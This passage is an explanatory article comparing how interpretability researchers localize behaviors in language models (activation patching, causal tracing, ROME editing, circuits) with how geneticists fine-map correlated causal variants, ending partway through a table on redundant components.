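# Why localizing behaviors to specific model components is often ambiguous

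## What does it mean to localize a behavior in a language model?

A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text using millions or billions of numerical weights. Engineers don't choose these weights by hand. Training adjusts them gradually until the predictions are good. To localize a behavior is to claim that particular parts of the model are responsible for it. The behavior might be recalling that the Space Needle is in Seattle or refusing a dangerous request. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call localization a basic goal of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms people can follow.

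Researchers try to localize behaviors partly for practical reasons. If a few components produce a behavior, engineers could repair or remove it by changing only those components. But the usual experiments often support several answers about which components are responsible, all about equally well. Geneticists have a similar problem. Neighboring DNA variants tend to be inherited together, so a statistical link with a disease often identifies a cluster of variants rather than the one that causes it.

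### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in much of the early work on localization, has 48 layers.

Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from the vectors of other tokens, in most models only earlier ones, to the vector of the current token. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes the result through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the activations of the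 block's neurons. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that for token i at layer l

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the vector leaving the layer, a is the attention block's contribution and m is the MLP block's. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

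This additive design makes it hard to assign responsibility for a behavior to particular layers. A layer can use what any earlier layer wrote, and what it writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Halfway up the stack, a token's vector is therefore a mixture of contributions from every block below.

A component is any part of the model that a researcher can single out and change, such as a layer, an MLP block, an attention head or a single neuron. Experiments often narrow it further to one token position, for example "the MLP block of layer 15 at the last token of the name". Researchers choose which size of component to test. Layers are few and easy to test one by one, but each does many things. Neurons are more specific, but there are too many possible groups of them to test, since n neurons form 2ⁿ groups, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest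 for the Right Mediator*. They add that a feature meaningful to humans may correspond to a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, rather than to particular neurons. Finding such a direction takes an extra tool, such as a separately trained classifier.

### Probing, ablation and patching

Before interventions became common, researchers relied heavily on probing. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's activations at a given location in the model. If the probe succeeds, information about the property is present there, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned a different property that correlates with the intended one. Mueller and colleagues therefore describe the method as correlational. They date the wider popularity of causal methods to 2020, when Jesse Vig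 and colleagues scored neurons and attention heads by how much intervening on them changed a model's output.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means overwriting a component's activation to see what the model can no longer do. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation over a dataset, or its activation on some other input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero is not a natural "off" position for an activation. Both zero and average ablation can remove several kinds of information at once. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If an ablation stops the model from answering "Rome", it may have removed any of this information.

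Activation patching is more selective, because it copies in an activation from a closely matched run. Zhang and Nanda set out three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and "Paris" becomes improbable.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved value from the clean run.

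If "Paris" returns in the third run, the component carried something that matters for the answer. The researcher repeats this run for each component of interest and compares the effects. One common measure is the probability of "Paris". Another is the gap between the model's raw scores for "Paris" and "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

The experiment can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, which uses a prompt about the Colosseum, patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that process the language. How the researcher corrupts the prompt can also change which components appear important.

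Patching can be done in two directions. The recipe above is denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and tests whether it is enough to restore the behavior. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the behavior depends on the original. The two can identify different components, as a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising identifies both. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output is not enough while the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted, whereas the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier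 computation. A researcher who ran only denoising could correctly report that one neuron restores the behavior, but would miss the head.

### Circuits, editing and steering

Few behaviors depend on a single component, so researchers also look for circuits. A circuit is a small subgraph of components and connections said to carry out a behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known example, a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. It explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers usually find a circuit. They pick a behavior, a set of prompts and a measure of success, choose how finely to divide the model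 into components, and then patch repeatedly to remove every connection that seems unnecessary. The paper introduces a program that automates the last step. For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, the program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small.

The standard test of a circuit is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior when the researcher ablates everything else. Conmy and colleagues run the circuit on the normal prompt, give every connection outside it the value it takes on a corrupted prompt, and compare the resulting probabilities with those of the intact model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc, and separates two goals that the word had covered: finding the parts that help performance on the task, and finding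 the parts that reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes. A faithful circuit is not necessarily the smallest one, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the literature typically tests only whether a set of components is sufficient.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares finding components to diagnosis and changing them to intervention. The two main kinds of intervention meant to alter what a model does are editing and steering. Editing changes the weights, so a successful edit persists and the model gives a new answer whenever the question comes up. Steering changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

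### Causal tracing, step by step

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising that became especially influential in the study of factual recall. Causal tracing corrupts the input with random noise, so it needs no second prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a worked example with the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of".

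The model first reads the sentence undisturbed. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and the researcher saves the activations at every token and layer. Next the model reads the sentence again with random Gaussian noise on the embeddings of the subject, which here spans the tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The words "is in the city of" stay intact, so the model still has the form of the question but has largely lost what the question is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001. For the third run the researcher keeps the noise but restores the saved activation at one token and one layer, and lets the model compute the remaining layers as usual. The quantity of interest is

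tracing effect = p(true answer | noised subject, restored activation) − p(true answer | noised subject)

If a restored activation brought the answer back completely, its effect in this example would be 0.922. If it raised the probability only to 0.462, its effect would be 0.461, half of the possible recovery. Repeating the third run for each token and layer gives a grid of effects, usually drawn as a heat map, where bright cells show which clean activations most increase the probability of the answer.

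Restoring the output of a single MLP block generally has almost no effect, so researchers restore several neighboring layers together. Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time, as in the published Space Needle trace. A bright cell at layer 15 of one of these maps therefore shows the effect of restoring a band of layers around it.

### What Meng and colleagues found, and the ROME edit

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. On average the model gave the correct answer a probability of 27.0%, and adding noise to the subject lowered this to 8.47%, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points. Restoration had strong effects in two regions of the grid. One was the last layers at the last token, which was expected because the prediction is computed from there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the "le" of "Needle".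 Restoring the full vector there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, a little under half of what the noise had removed. When they restored the blocks' contributions separately, the MLP blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

They then restored a clean vector at the subject's last token as before, but froze the later MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern. Based on these results, they proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take a representation of the subject as input and output facts about it, which accumulate in the residual stream until attention copies them to the end of the sentence.

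Those figures are averages, and individual facts could differ considerably from them. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, so their hypothesis was less specific about layers than later summaries of it tend to be.

If that conjecture is right and any middle layer will do, it should be possible to pick one and write a new fact into it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. Given a vector k that represents a subject, the product Wk is a vector that encodes the model's stored information about that subject. To make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME takes three steps.

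1. It finds the key k by running the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the neuron activations at the last token of the name.
2. It searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the block's output at that token. A penalty term discourages values that would change the model's general idea of what the Space Needle is.
3. It replaces W with a new matrix W′ that returns v for the key k and disturbs other memories as little as possible.

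The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is a matrix that summarizes which keys commonly occur, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, as required. For any other key, the output changes in proportion to the key's dot product with C⁻¹k. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the total change small across common keys. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. The change is regular enough that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify the edited layer.

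ROME worked well when Meng and colleagues tested it on 7,500 false statements. They counted how often the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It did so for 100.0% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100.0% on the edited prompts, but only 40.4% on the similar subjects. However, ROME changed one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so a new answer about the Space Needle did not carry over to questions about Seattle's landmarks. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly where the traces had been strongest, and Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation.

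This work is now dated, though parts of it have held up. Heimersheim and Nanda report that patching with Gaussian noise has since become uncommon. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the traces on newer models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found the same early MLP region. But Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that attention in the earliest layers mattered more than the MLP blocks in smaller Qwen-based models. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that recalling a fact usually took several layers in the two models they studied, and that about four facts in five could also be recalled through a different set of layers. They call the view that facts sit in specific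 MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

### Two claims that often run together

A statement such as "the model stores this fact in layer 15" can mean that layer 15 carries information about the fact while the model processes a sentence. It can also mean that layer 15 is the place to intervene to change the model's answer. Causal tracing is relevant to the first claim because it measures what a clean activation can restore, on a given prompt, after noise has wiped out the subject. The second claim is about the effect of changing weights, and it implies that intervening in other layers would work less well.

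ROME made it easy to confuse where information is with where to change it, because Meng and colleagues used traces to choose where to edit and then treated the success of the edits as support for the traces. Hase and colleagues found that tracing effects hardly predict which layer is best to edit. They conclude that the two methods answer different questions, so a trace can be right about where the information is without showing where to change it. To establish where to change it, one has to try the edit at other layers too, including those where the trace is weak.

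## How does genetic fine-mapping deal with correlated variants?

Geneticists looking for the DNA variant behind a disease can rarely narrow the search to one. They use statistical methods called fine-mapping, which usually produce a short list of candidates, the probability that each one is causal, and the probability that the list contains a causal variant. These methods rely mostly on correlations, because nobody can rerun a person's life with one letter of DNA changed, as researchers can rerun a language model with one activation changed.

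### Association studies and linkage disequilibrium

Fine-mapping starts from a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which compares many people, often hundreds of thousands, at millions of places where human DNA commonly varies. Most of these variants are differences in a single letter. At each one, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given version, or allele. Researchers use regression on one variant at a time to estimate how a trait, such as height or having schizophrenia, changes with the number of copies. Dividing this estimate by its standard error gives a z-score. Because the study runs so many tests, a variant conventionally counts as significant only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which requires a z-score above about 5.5 or below about −5.5.

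A parent's two copies of a chromosome swap segments at only a few places before one goes to the child, which is why neighboring variants tend to stay together and significant ones come in clusters. The resulting correlation between variants is linkage disequilibrium (LD). If alleles A and B have frequencies f_A and f_B, and a share f_AB of chromosomes carries both, then

D = f_AB − f_A f_B

r² = D² / [f_A(1 − f_A) f_B(1 − f_B)]

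D is zero when the alleles occur independently of each other, and r² is the square of their correlation coefficient r. Suppose each allele sits on 30% of chromosomes and 28% of chromosomes carry both. If the alleles were independent, only 9% would carry both, so D is 0.19, r is about 0.90 and r² is about 0.82. When r² equals 1, either variant can be predicted exactly from the other. In *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) note that typical fine-mapping data contain many pairs of variants with correlations above 0.99, and some with correlations of exactly 1.

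### Why the strongest association may not be causal

A variant with no effect of its own can still show a strong association if it is in LD with one that has an effect. On a standardized scale, the effect that a one-variant-at-a-time study expects to find for variant j is

β_j = λ_j + Σ r_jk λ_k, summed over all other variants k

where λ is a variant's true causal effect. An inert variant whose correlation with a causal neighbor is 0.98 therefore shows 98% of the neighbor's effect, and chance can easily close the remaining gap. If the causal variant has an expected z-score of 6, the inert one has an expected z-score of 5.88. The noise in the two scores is also correlated, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of just 0.2. The inert variant then comes out ahead in about 27% of studies. With a dozen such neighbors, the causal variant has an even smaller chance of ranking first.

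Besides chance, correlation between variants can give a non-causal variant the strongest association. Li and Zhou's *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants* illustrates this with a region of five variants in which the third and fifth are causal, but the fourth has the smallest p-value because it is correlated with both. If a non-causal variant has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two equally strong, uncorrelated causal variants, its apparent effect is 1.2 times as large as either real one. The causal variant may also be missing from the data, in which case the top association necessarily belongs to a non-causal variant correlated with it.

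One remedy is to put all the variants into a single regression, which estimates each effect while holding the others fixed. But correlation makes those estimates very imprecise. For two variants with correlation r, the standard errors grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). When r is 0.99, this factor is about 7, so the study would need about fifty times as many people to be as precise as it would be with uncorrelated variants. When r is exactly 1, the regression has no unique solution.

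Geneticists long relied on stepwise selection, in which they pick the variant with the strongest association, adjust for it, and repeat until no significant association remains. In Li and Zhou's five-variant region, this procedure selects the fourth variant and then the fifth, but never the third. It also returns a single list and doesn't indicate that another list would have fitted the data equally well.

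### The method for a single causal variant

The simplest Bayesian method assumes that a region contains exactly one causal variant and that the study measured it. Each variant then stands for a separate hypothesis, and a Bayes factor measures the evidence for it: how many times more probable the data are if this variant has an effect than if no variant in the region does. A convenient approximation requires only the z-score and the standard error:

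ABF = √(1 − K) × exp(K z² / 2), where K = W / (W + V)

V is the squared standard error of the estimated effect. W is the variance of the effect sizes the researcher expects before seeing the data. K is a shrinkage factor between 0 and 1 that approaches 1 when V is much smaller than W.

If every variant is equally likely to be causal before the study, dividing a variant's Bayes factor by the sum of all the variants' Bayes factors gives its posterior inclusion probability (PIP), the probability that it is causal given the data and the assumptions. To build a 95% credible set, the researcher adds variants, highest PIP first, until their PIPs total more than 95%.

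Take three variants with z-scores of 6.0, 5.8 and 5.0, equal priors, equal standard errors and a shrinkage factor of 0.9.

| Variant | z-score | Approximate Bayes factor | PIP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 3,430,000 | 0.739 | 0.739 |
| B | 5.8 | 1,190,000 | 0.256 | 0.995 |
| C | 5.0 | 24,300 | 0.005 | 1.000 |

The credible set consists of variants A and B. A is nearly three times as probable as B, but its probability of 0.74 is far too low to rule out B. Variant C has a Bayes factor of over 24,000, which would be strong evidence if C were the only candidate, but it is excluded because A and B explain the data much better.

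This calculation does not use or need LD, because correlated variants have similar z-scores and therefore get similar PIPs.

However, assuming exactly one causal variant forces the PIPs to add up to 1 even where there is hardly any signal. With z-scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0, the same formula gives PIPs of 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13, although the largest Bayes factor is only 1.9. Researchers usually avoid this problem by fine-mapping only regions with a strong association. If a region has two causal variants, the method tends to favor the variant with the strongest overall association, which may not be causal.

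### SuSiE: one credible set for each signal

Allowing for several causal variants makes the problem much larger, because p variants can form 2ᵖ combinations. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues found a way to reuse the easy single-variant calculation. Their method is SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects", and it models the trait as

y = Xb + e, with b = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L

Here y holds the trait values, X the genotypes, b the effects of the variants and e the noise. Each of the L vectors on the right has exactly one non-zero entry, so it represents one causal variant whose identity is unknown. The fitting procedure works as follows:

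1. Set all L effects to zero.
2. Choose one effect, and subtract from the trait everything that the other effects currently explain.
3. Run the single-variant method on what is left. This gives every variant a probability of being the one behind this effect.
4. Update the effect by averaging over those probabilities, then move to the next one. Keep cycling through all L effects until the numbers settle.

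This resembles stepwise selection, but step 3 keeps a distribution over variants instead of only the top variant. The procedure also revises its early choices in light of later ones. The result approximates the full Bayesian answer, and the method is fast enough for regions with thousands of variants. Li and Zhou cite a simulation with three causal variants in which SuSiE ran dozens of times faster than FINEMAP, a popular program that searches through combinations of variants.

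Each effect has its own probabilities, so each yields its own credible set. If α_lj is the probability that variant j is behind effect l, the variant's overall PIP is

PIP_j = 1 − (1 − α_1j)(1 − α_2j) … (1 − α_Lj)

For a region with three detectable signals, SuSiE should produce three credible sets, each with a high probability of containing at least one causal variant. Some earlier methods tried to build a single set containing every causal variant. Wang and colleagues argue that this cannot be done without strong assumptions, because a finite dataset cannot rule out that some variant outside the set has a tiny effect. For the same reason, a variant outside SuSiE's credible sets may still have an effect.

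The user has to choose L without knowing how many causal variants there are. Setting it too high, for instance at 10, does little harm, because the surplus effects spread their probability thinly over the whole region. However, these effects produce very large credible sets of mostly uncorrelated variants, which don't help locate a causal variant. SuSiE removes these sets with a purity filter. Purity is the smallest absolute correlation between any two variants in a set, and Wang and colleagues discard sets with a purity below 0.5. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, but nearly all the sets they saw had a purity either above 0.95 or below 0.05, so a different threshold would have changed little.

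### When two variants are perfectly correlated

Wang and colleagues explain the purpose of their method with an example of four variants, of which 1 and 4 are causal. In every participant, variant 1 matches variant 2, and variant 3 matches variant 4. The data can show that 1 or 2 has an effect and that 3 or 4 has an effect, but no analysis of them can establish that the causal variants are 1 and 4, however many people take part.

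Most standard methods give a different answer. Stepwise selection picks one variant from each pair arbitrarily. The elastic net, a form of regression that keeps correlated variables together, selects all four. Methods that limit the share of false discoveries select none, since no single variant is certain enough. Some procedures even attach highly significant p-values to the wrong variants, because they measure how precisely an effect is estimated within the chosen model, not whether that model is right.

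SuSiE gives each of the four variants a PIP of about 0.5 and reports two credible sets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The sets are needed because the PIPs would also all be 0.5 if the causal pair were either 1 and 2 together or 3 and 4 together. SuSiE always treats identical variants with equal priors the same way, so the order of the columns in a data file cannot determine which one looks causal.

### What makes a credible set smaller

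Larger samples help as long as the correlation is not perfect. If the study in the worked example had four times as many people and the estimated effects stayed the same, the z-scores would double to 12.0, 11.6 and 10.0. Variant A's PIP would rise to 0.99, and A would form a credible set by itself. In practice the estimates would also shift, and B might turn out to be the stronger candidate.

Fine-mapping complex traits requires very large samples. In *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues analyzed 48 traits with SBayesRC, which fits variants across the whole genome together. They obtained 19,863 90% credible sets, with a median size of five variants. They estimated that these sets captured only 0.9% of all causal variants, although those variants had larger effects than most and accounted for about 18% of the heritability that common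 variants explain. They predict that accounting for half of that heritability would require about two million people for an average trait and around four million for cognitive traits.

Adding people from a different population can help separate correlated variants more than adding people from the same one. Correlation between variants (LD) depends on a population's history and is generally weaker in populations of African ancestry. Suppose two variants have a correlation of 0.99 in a European sample and 0.3 in an African one, and only the first is causal. Both show nearly the same signal in the European sample, but in the African sample the non-causal variant's expected signal is only 30% of the causal one's. This comparison works only if the same variant is causal in both groups. Li and Zhou describe methods that assume this, such as SuSiEx, and a more flexible one, MESuSiE, that also allows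 for variants that are causal in only one ancestry.

Researchers can also bring in outside knowledge through the prior. A variant that changes a protein, or that sits in a stretch of DNA that evolution has preserved across species, is a better candidate than one in a stretch with no known function. If such information made variant B five times as likely as A to be causal before the study, B's PIP in the worked example would rise from 0.26 to 0.63 and A's would fall to 0.37, even though the z-scores would stay the same.

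Wu and colleagues saw this happen at FTO, a gene whose surrounding region is strongly associated with body weight. Two methods produced the same credible set of five variants, in which every pair had an r² of at least 0.997. The method without functional information ranked the variant with the strongest association first. SBayesRC instead ranked rs1421085 first, with a PIP of 0.47, probably because that variant's position is conserved across species. Earlier laboratory studies had already identified rs1421085 as causal, so the prior improved the ranking in this case. But the association data barely distinguished between the five variants, so a misleading annotation would have changed the ranking just as easily.

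### When the probabilities are wrong

PIPs are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of variants with a PIP of 0.9 are causal. Geneticists can check this in simulations, where they know which variants are causal, but in real data they mostly don't know. *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects* (Cui, Elzur et al., 2024) therefore used an indirect test. It fine-mapped ten traits in about 366,000 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study, and again in a random subsample of 100,000. A variant failed to replicate if its PIP was above 0.9 in the subsample but below 0.1 in the full sample. Of the variants with a PIP above 0.9 in the subsample, 15% of SuSiE's and 12% of FINEMAP's failed to replicate. If the PIPs had been calibrated, only about 2% of these variants should have been non-causal.

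A variant that fails to replicate in a larger analysis may still be causal, since the larger analysis could be wrong. Cui and colleagues therefore checked how often the variants were in coding or regulatory DNA. Those that failed to replicate were there less often than those that replicated, which suggests that many were false positives. But they were there more often than variants in general, so some of them are probably causal.

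To find the cause, Cui and colleagues simulated traits that violated the methods' assumptions. Noise in the genotypes and unusual distributions of effect sizes made little difference. The main problem was the assumption that only a few variants in a region affect the trait. When a large number of small effects accounted for 75% of the heritability, only about 80% of variants with a PIP of at least 0.9 were causal, instead of the expected 97%. The researchers counted variants with small effects as causal, so a narrow definition of "causal" does not explain the shortfall.

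The modified methods SuSiE-inf and FINEMAP-inf give every variant a small random effect and look for a few larger effects on top. This improved calibration, but Li and Zhou note that it only partly resolved the replication failures. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the new methods performed reasonably well when causal variants were scattered at random, but poorly when concentrated among common variants in strong LD.

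Errors in the estimated LD can also mislead fine-mapping. Privacy rules often prevent researchers from sharing individual genomes, so many analyses use only published z-scores. Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mapping from summary data with the "Sum of Single Effects" model*, adapted SuSiE to such data, with the correlations estimated from a separate reference panel. Those estimates will be inaccurate if the panel is too small or its members differ in ancestry from the people in the study. Suppose a causal variant has a z-score of 6.0 and an inert neighbor has 5.7, because their true correlation is 0.95. If the correlation estimated from the panel is 0.6, the neighbor's predicted z-score is only 3.6. The software can account for the excess only by adding a second causal variant, so it gives the inert neighbor a high PIP.

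Studies that pool results from several cohorts are especially vulnerable, because the cohorts may have measured different variants in different ways. *FINEMAP-miss* (2025) reports that ordinary FINEMAP was severely miscalibrated in simulated pooled studies with missing genotype information, with far fewer causal variants than the PIPs implied at most PIP levels. Filling in the missing statistics before the analysis largely solved the problem. Other tools compare each z-score with the value predicted from its neighbors and flag mismatches.

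The evidence on unmeasured causal variants is less clear. A causal variant lost during quality control cannot appear in any credible set, and Li and Zhou warn that its loss also distorts the PIPs of the remaining variants. But Cui and colleagues removed causal variants this way in their simulations and found no resulting miscalibration.

Even a well-calibrated PIP describes causality in a statistical sense, and laboratory tests do not always confirm it. Li and Zhou cite a study of psychiatric disorders that found 683 variants able to change gene activity in human neural progenitor cells. Three fine-mapping methods all included the same 198 of these in their credible sets, but 438 were in none of the sets. It is hard to tell whether the fine-mapping or the laboratory test is misleading about those 438, because a variant that changes gene activity in a dish may have no effect on the disease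 in a living person.

### From a causal variant to a drug target

Even when fine-mapping identifies the right variant, the variant's location can be a poor guide to what a drug should target. The standard example is rs1421085, which lies in a part of the FTO gene that does not code for protein. Laboratory experiments indicate that it affects body weight by changing the activity of two other genes farther along the chromosome, IRX3 and IRX5. A company that developed a drug against the FTO protein based on the variant's position would probably have chosen the wrong target.

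The size of a variant's effect can also be a misleading guide to its gene's importance. The gene HMGCR encodes an enzyme the body uses to make cholesterol. Common variants near it change cholesterol levels only slightly, so an association study alone would make the gene look unimportant. Yet statins, which block the same enzyme, lower cholesterol substantially. A common variant may alter a gene's activity by a few percent, while a drug can shut down most of the protein's function.

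Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested whether HMGCR is typical. They compiled 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug programs. They counted a pair as genetically supported if human genetic studies linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. Programs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first phase of clinical trials to the market. Among programs supported by association studies, the size of the genetic effect made no significant difference to the chance of success.

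The advantage grew with confidence about which gene was responsible. It reached a factor of 3.7 for support from a catalog of inherited disorders, where the responsible gene is usually well established. King, Davis and Degner (2019) also found, in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved*, that genetic evidence more than doubled the rate of approval when the causal gene was clear. Accurate localization therefore seems to help in choosing where to intervene, if it identifies the gene and not just the variant.

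The figure of 2.6 has held up, but it depends on the trial data used. *ct-validation* (Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with independent software and obtained 2.72 when matching the original method, compared with the original 2.63. A curated public source of trial data gave a similar result, but pooling several public trial registries lowered the ratio to between 1.5 and 1.6. The paper attributes most of the drop to the registries' broad and imprecise lists of which disease each drug was meant to treat. Changing the source of the genetic evidence had much less effect.

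These comparisons are also retrospective. Most of the genetic support that Minikel and colleagues counted was discovered after the drug programs had begun, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* (2023) cautions that choosing targets in advance by their genetics might not bring the same benefit. King and colleagues found that the advantage held for later outcomes, but only for genes that cause inherited disorders.

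A higher success rate also doesn't mean that most genes with an association make good drug targets. Minikel and colleagues report that 4 of the 19 genes linked to inherited forms of type 2 diabetes are targets of marketed drugs. Association studies before 2020 had implicated 217 genes in the disease, but only one marketed drug had a target supported by those studies alone.

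## Why can several components each look responsible?

Correlation can make several components of a language model look responsible for the same behavior, just as correlation between neighboring variants is the main reason geneticists end up with several candidates. One component may also pass its result to another, so that changing either has the same effect. Two components may do the same job, or later components may make up for a missing one. Sometimes the researcher has changed several layers at once. Small made-up models show how each of these causes affects an experiment.

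### Correlated activations

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each write a number into the residual stream that reflects whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Over many sentences, the two numbers have a correlation r of 0.99. The model's preference for "are" over "is" equals A's number, and no later component uses B's. A probe for plural subjects will succeed on both heads. B's number alone predicts 98% (r²) of the variation in the model's preference, even though B has no effect on that preference.

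More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem, because there is more than one reasonable way to credit information that two variables share. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, study the inputs of predictive models, such as genes whose activity rises and falls together, but the arithmetic is the same for heads. One common measure drops a variable, refits the prediction without it and records the loss of accuracy, so it treats shared information as redundant. If the model's preference were A + B, either head alone would explain 99.5% of the explained variation, but both would look nearly useless by this measure because dropping either one would lose only 0.5%.

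Du and colleagues propose an alternative that divides shared information among all the variables that carry it. For normally distributed variables and a linear relationship, this method reduces to a classical formula. In the original example, where only A has any influence, the formula gives A 51% of the importance and B 49%. This is a sensible description of which heads carry the signal, but it would badly mislead an engineer who wanted to know which head to change.

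Ablation shows that A is responsible here, because replacing A's activation changes the model's preference and replacing B's does not. Correlation alone is therefore a problem for probes and other methods that only observe the model, but the remaining causes also affect methods that intervene.

### Chains

Suppose head A copies a value from the input, neuron B copies A's value, and the output equals B. The value is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If a researcher denoises A by restoring its clean activation in the corrupted run, B recomputes its activation from A and the output returns to 1. Denoising B instead also returns the output to 1, even though A is still corrupted. Each component recovers 100% of the behavior, so the two effects add up to 200%, and the effects in a chain of five such components would add up to 500%.

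Patching effects are therefore not shares of a fixed total. The heat maps from causal tracing probably contain chains of this kind. If attention copies a fact from the end of the subject to the end of the sentence, as Meng and colleagues proposed, the two bright regions of their maps show the same information at two stages, and adding their effects would count it twice.

Patching whole components also can't establish how they are connected. Component A might affect the output only through component B, or A might write to the output directly while B reads from A and amplifies or dampens A's effect. In both cases, patching either component changes the output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their work on the indirect-object circuit, distinguishes these cases by patching an activation along chosen routes only. Patching just the direct route from A to the output has an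 effect only in the second case.

Effects along a chain can also cancel. Suppose A adds 1 to the output directly but also activates B, which subtracts 1. Ablating A then leaves the output unchanged, although A affects B and B affects the output. Philosophers call this a failure of transitivity, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) lists it as one of two general problems for methods based on interventions. Near-cancellation occurs in practice. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) examined components that a fast approximation to activation patching had wrongly ranked as unimportant. One had a direct effect 12.2 times as large as its total effect, because its indirect effects almost offset the direct one.

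### Redundancy

Now let A and B work side by side, and let a third component combine them. It could act as an OR gate, for which either input is enough, or as an AND gate, which requires both. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the adder, in which each input supplies part of the output. With clean inputs of 1 and corrupted inputs of 0, patching has these effects:

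| Type of gate | Noising one input | Noising both | Denoising one input | Denoising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adder, equal halves | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

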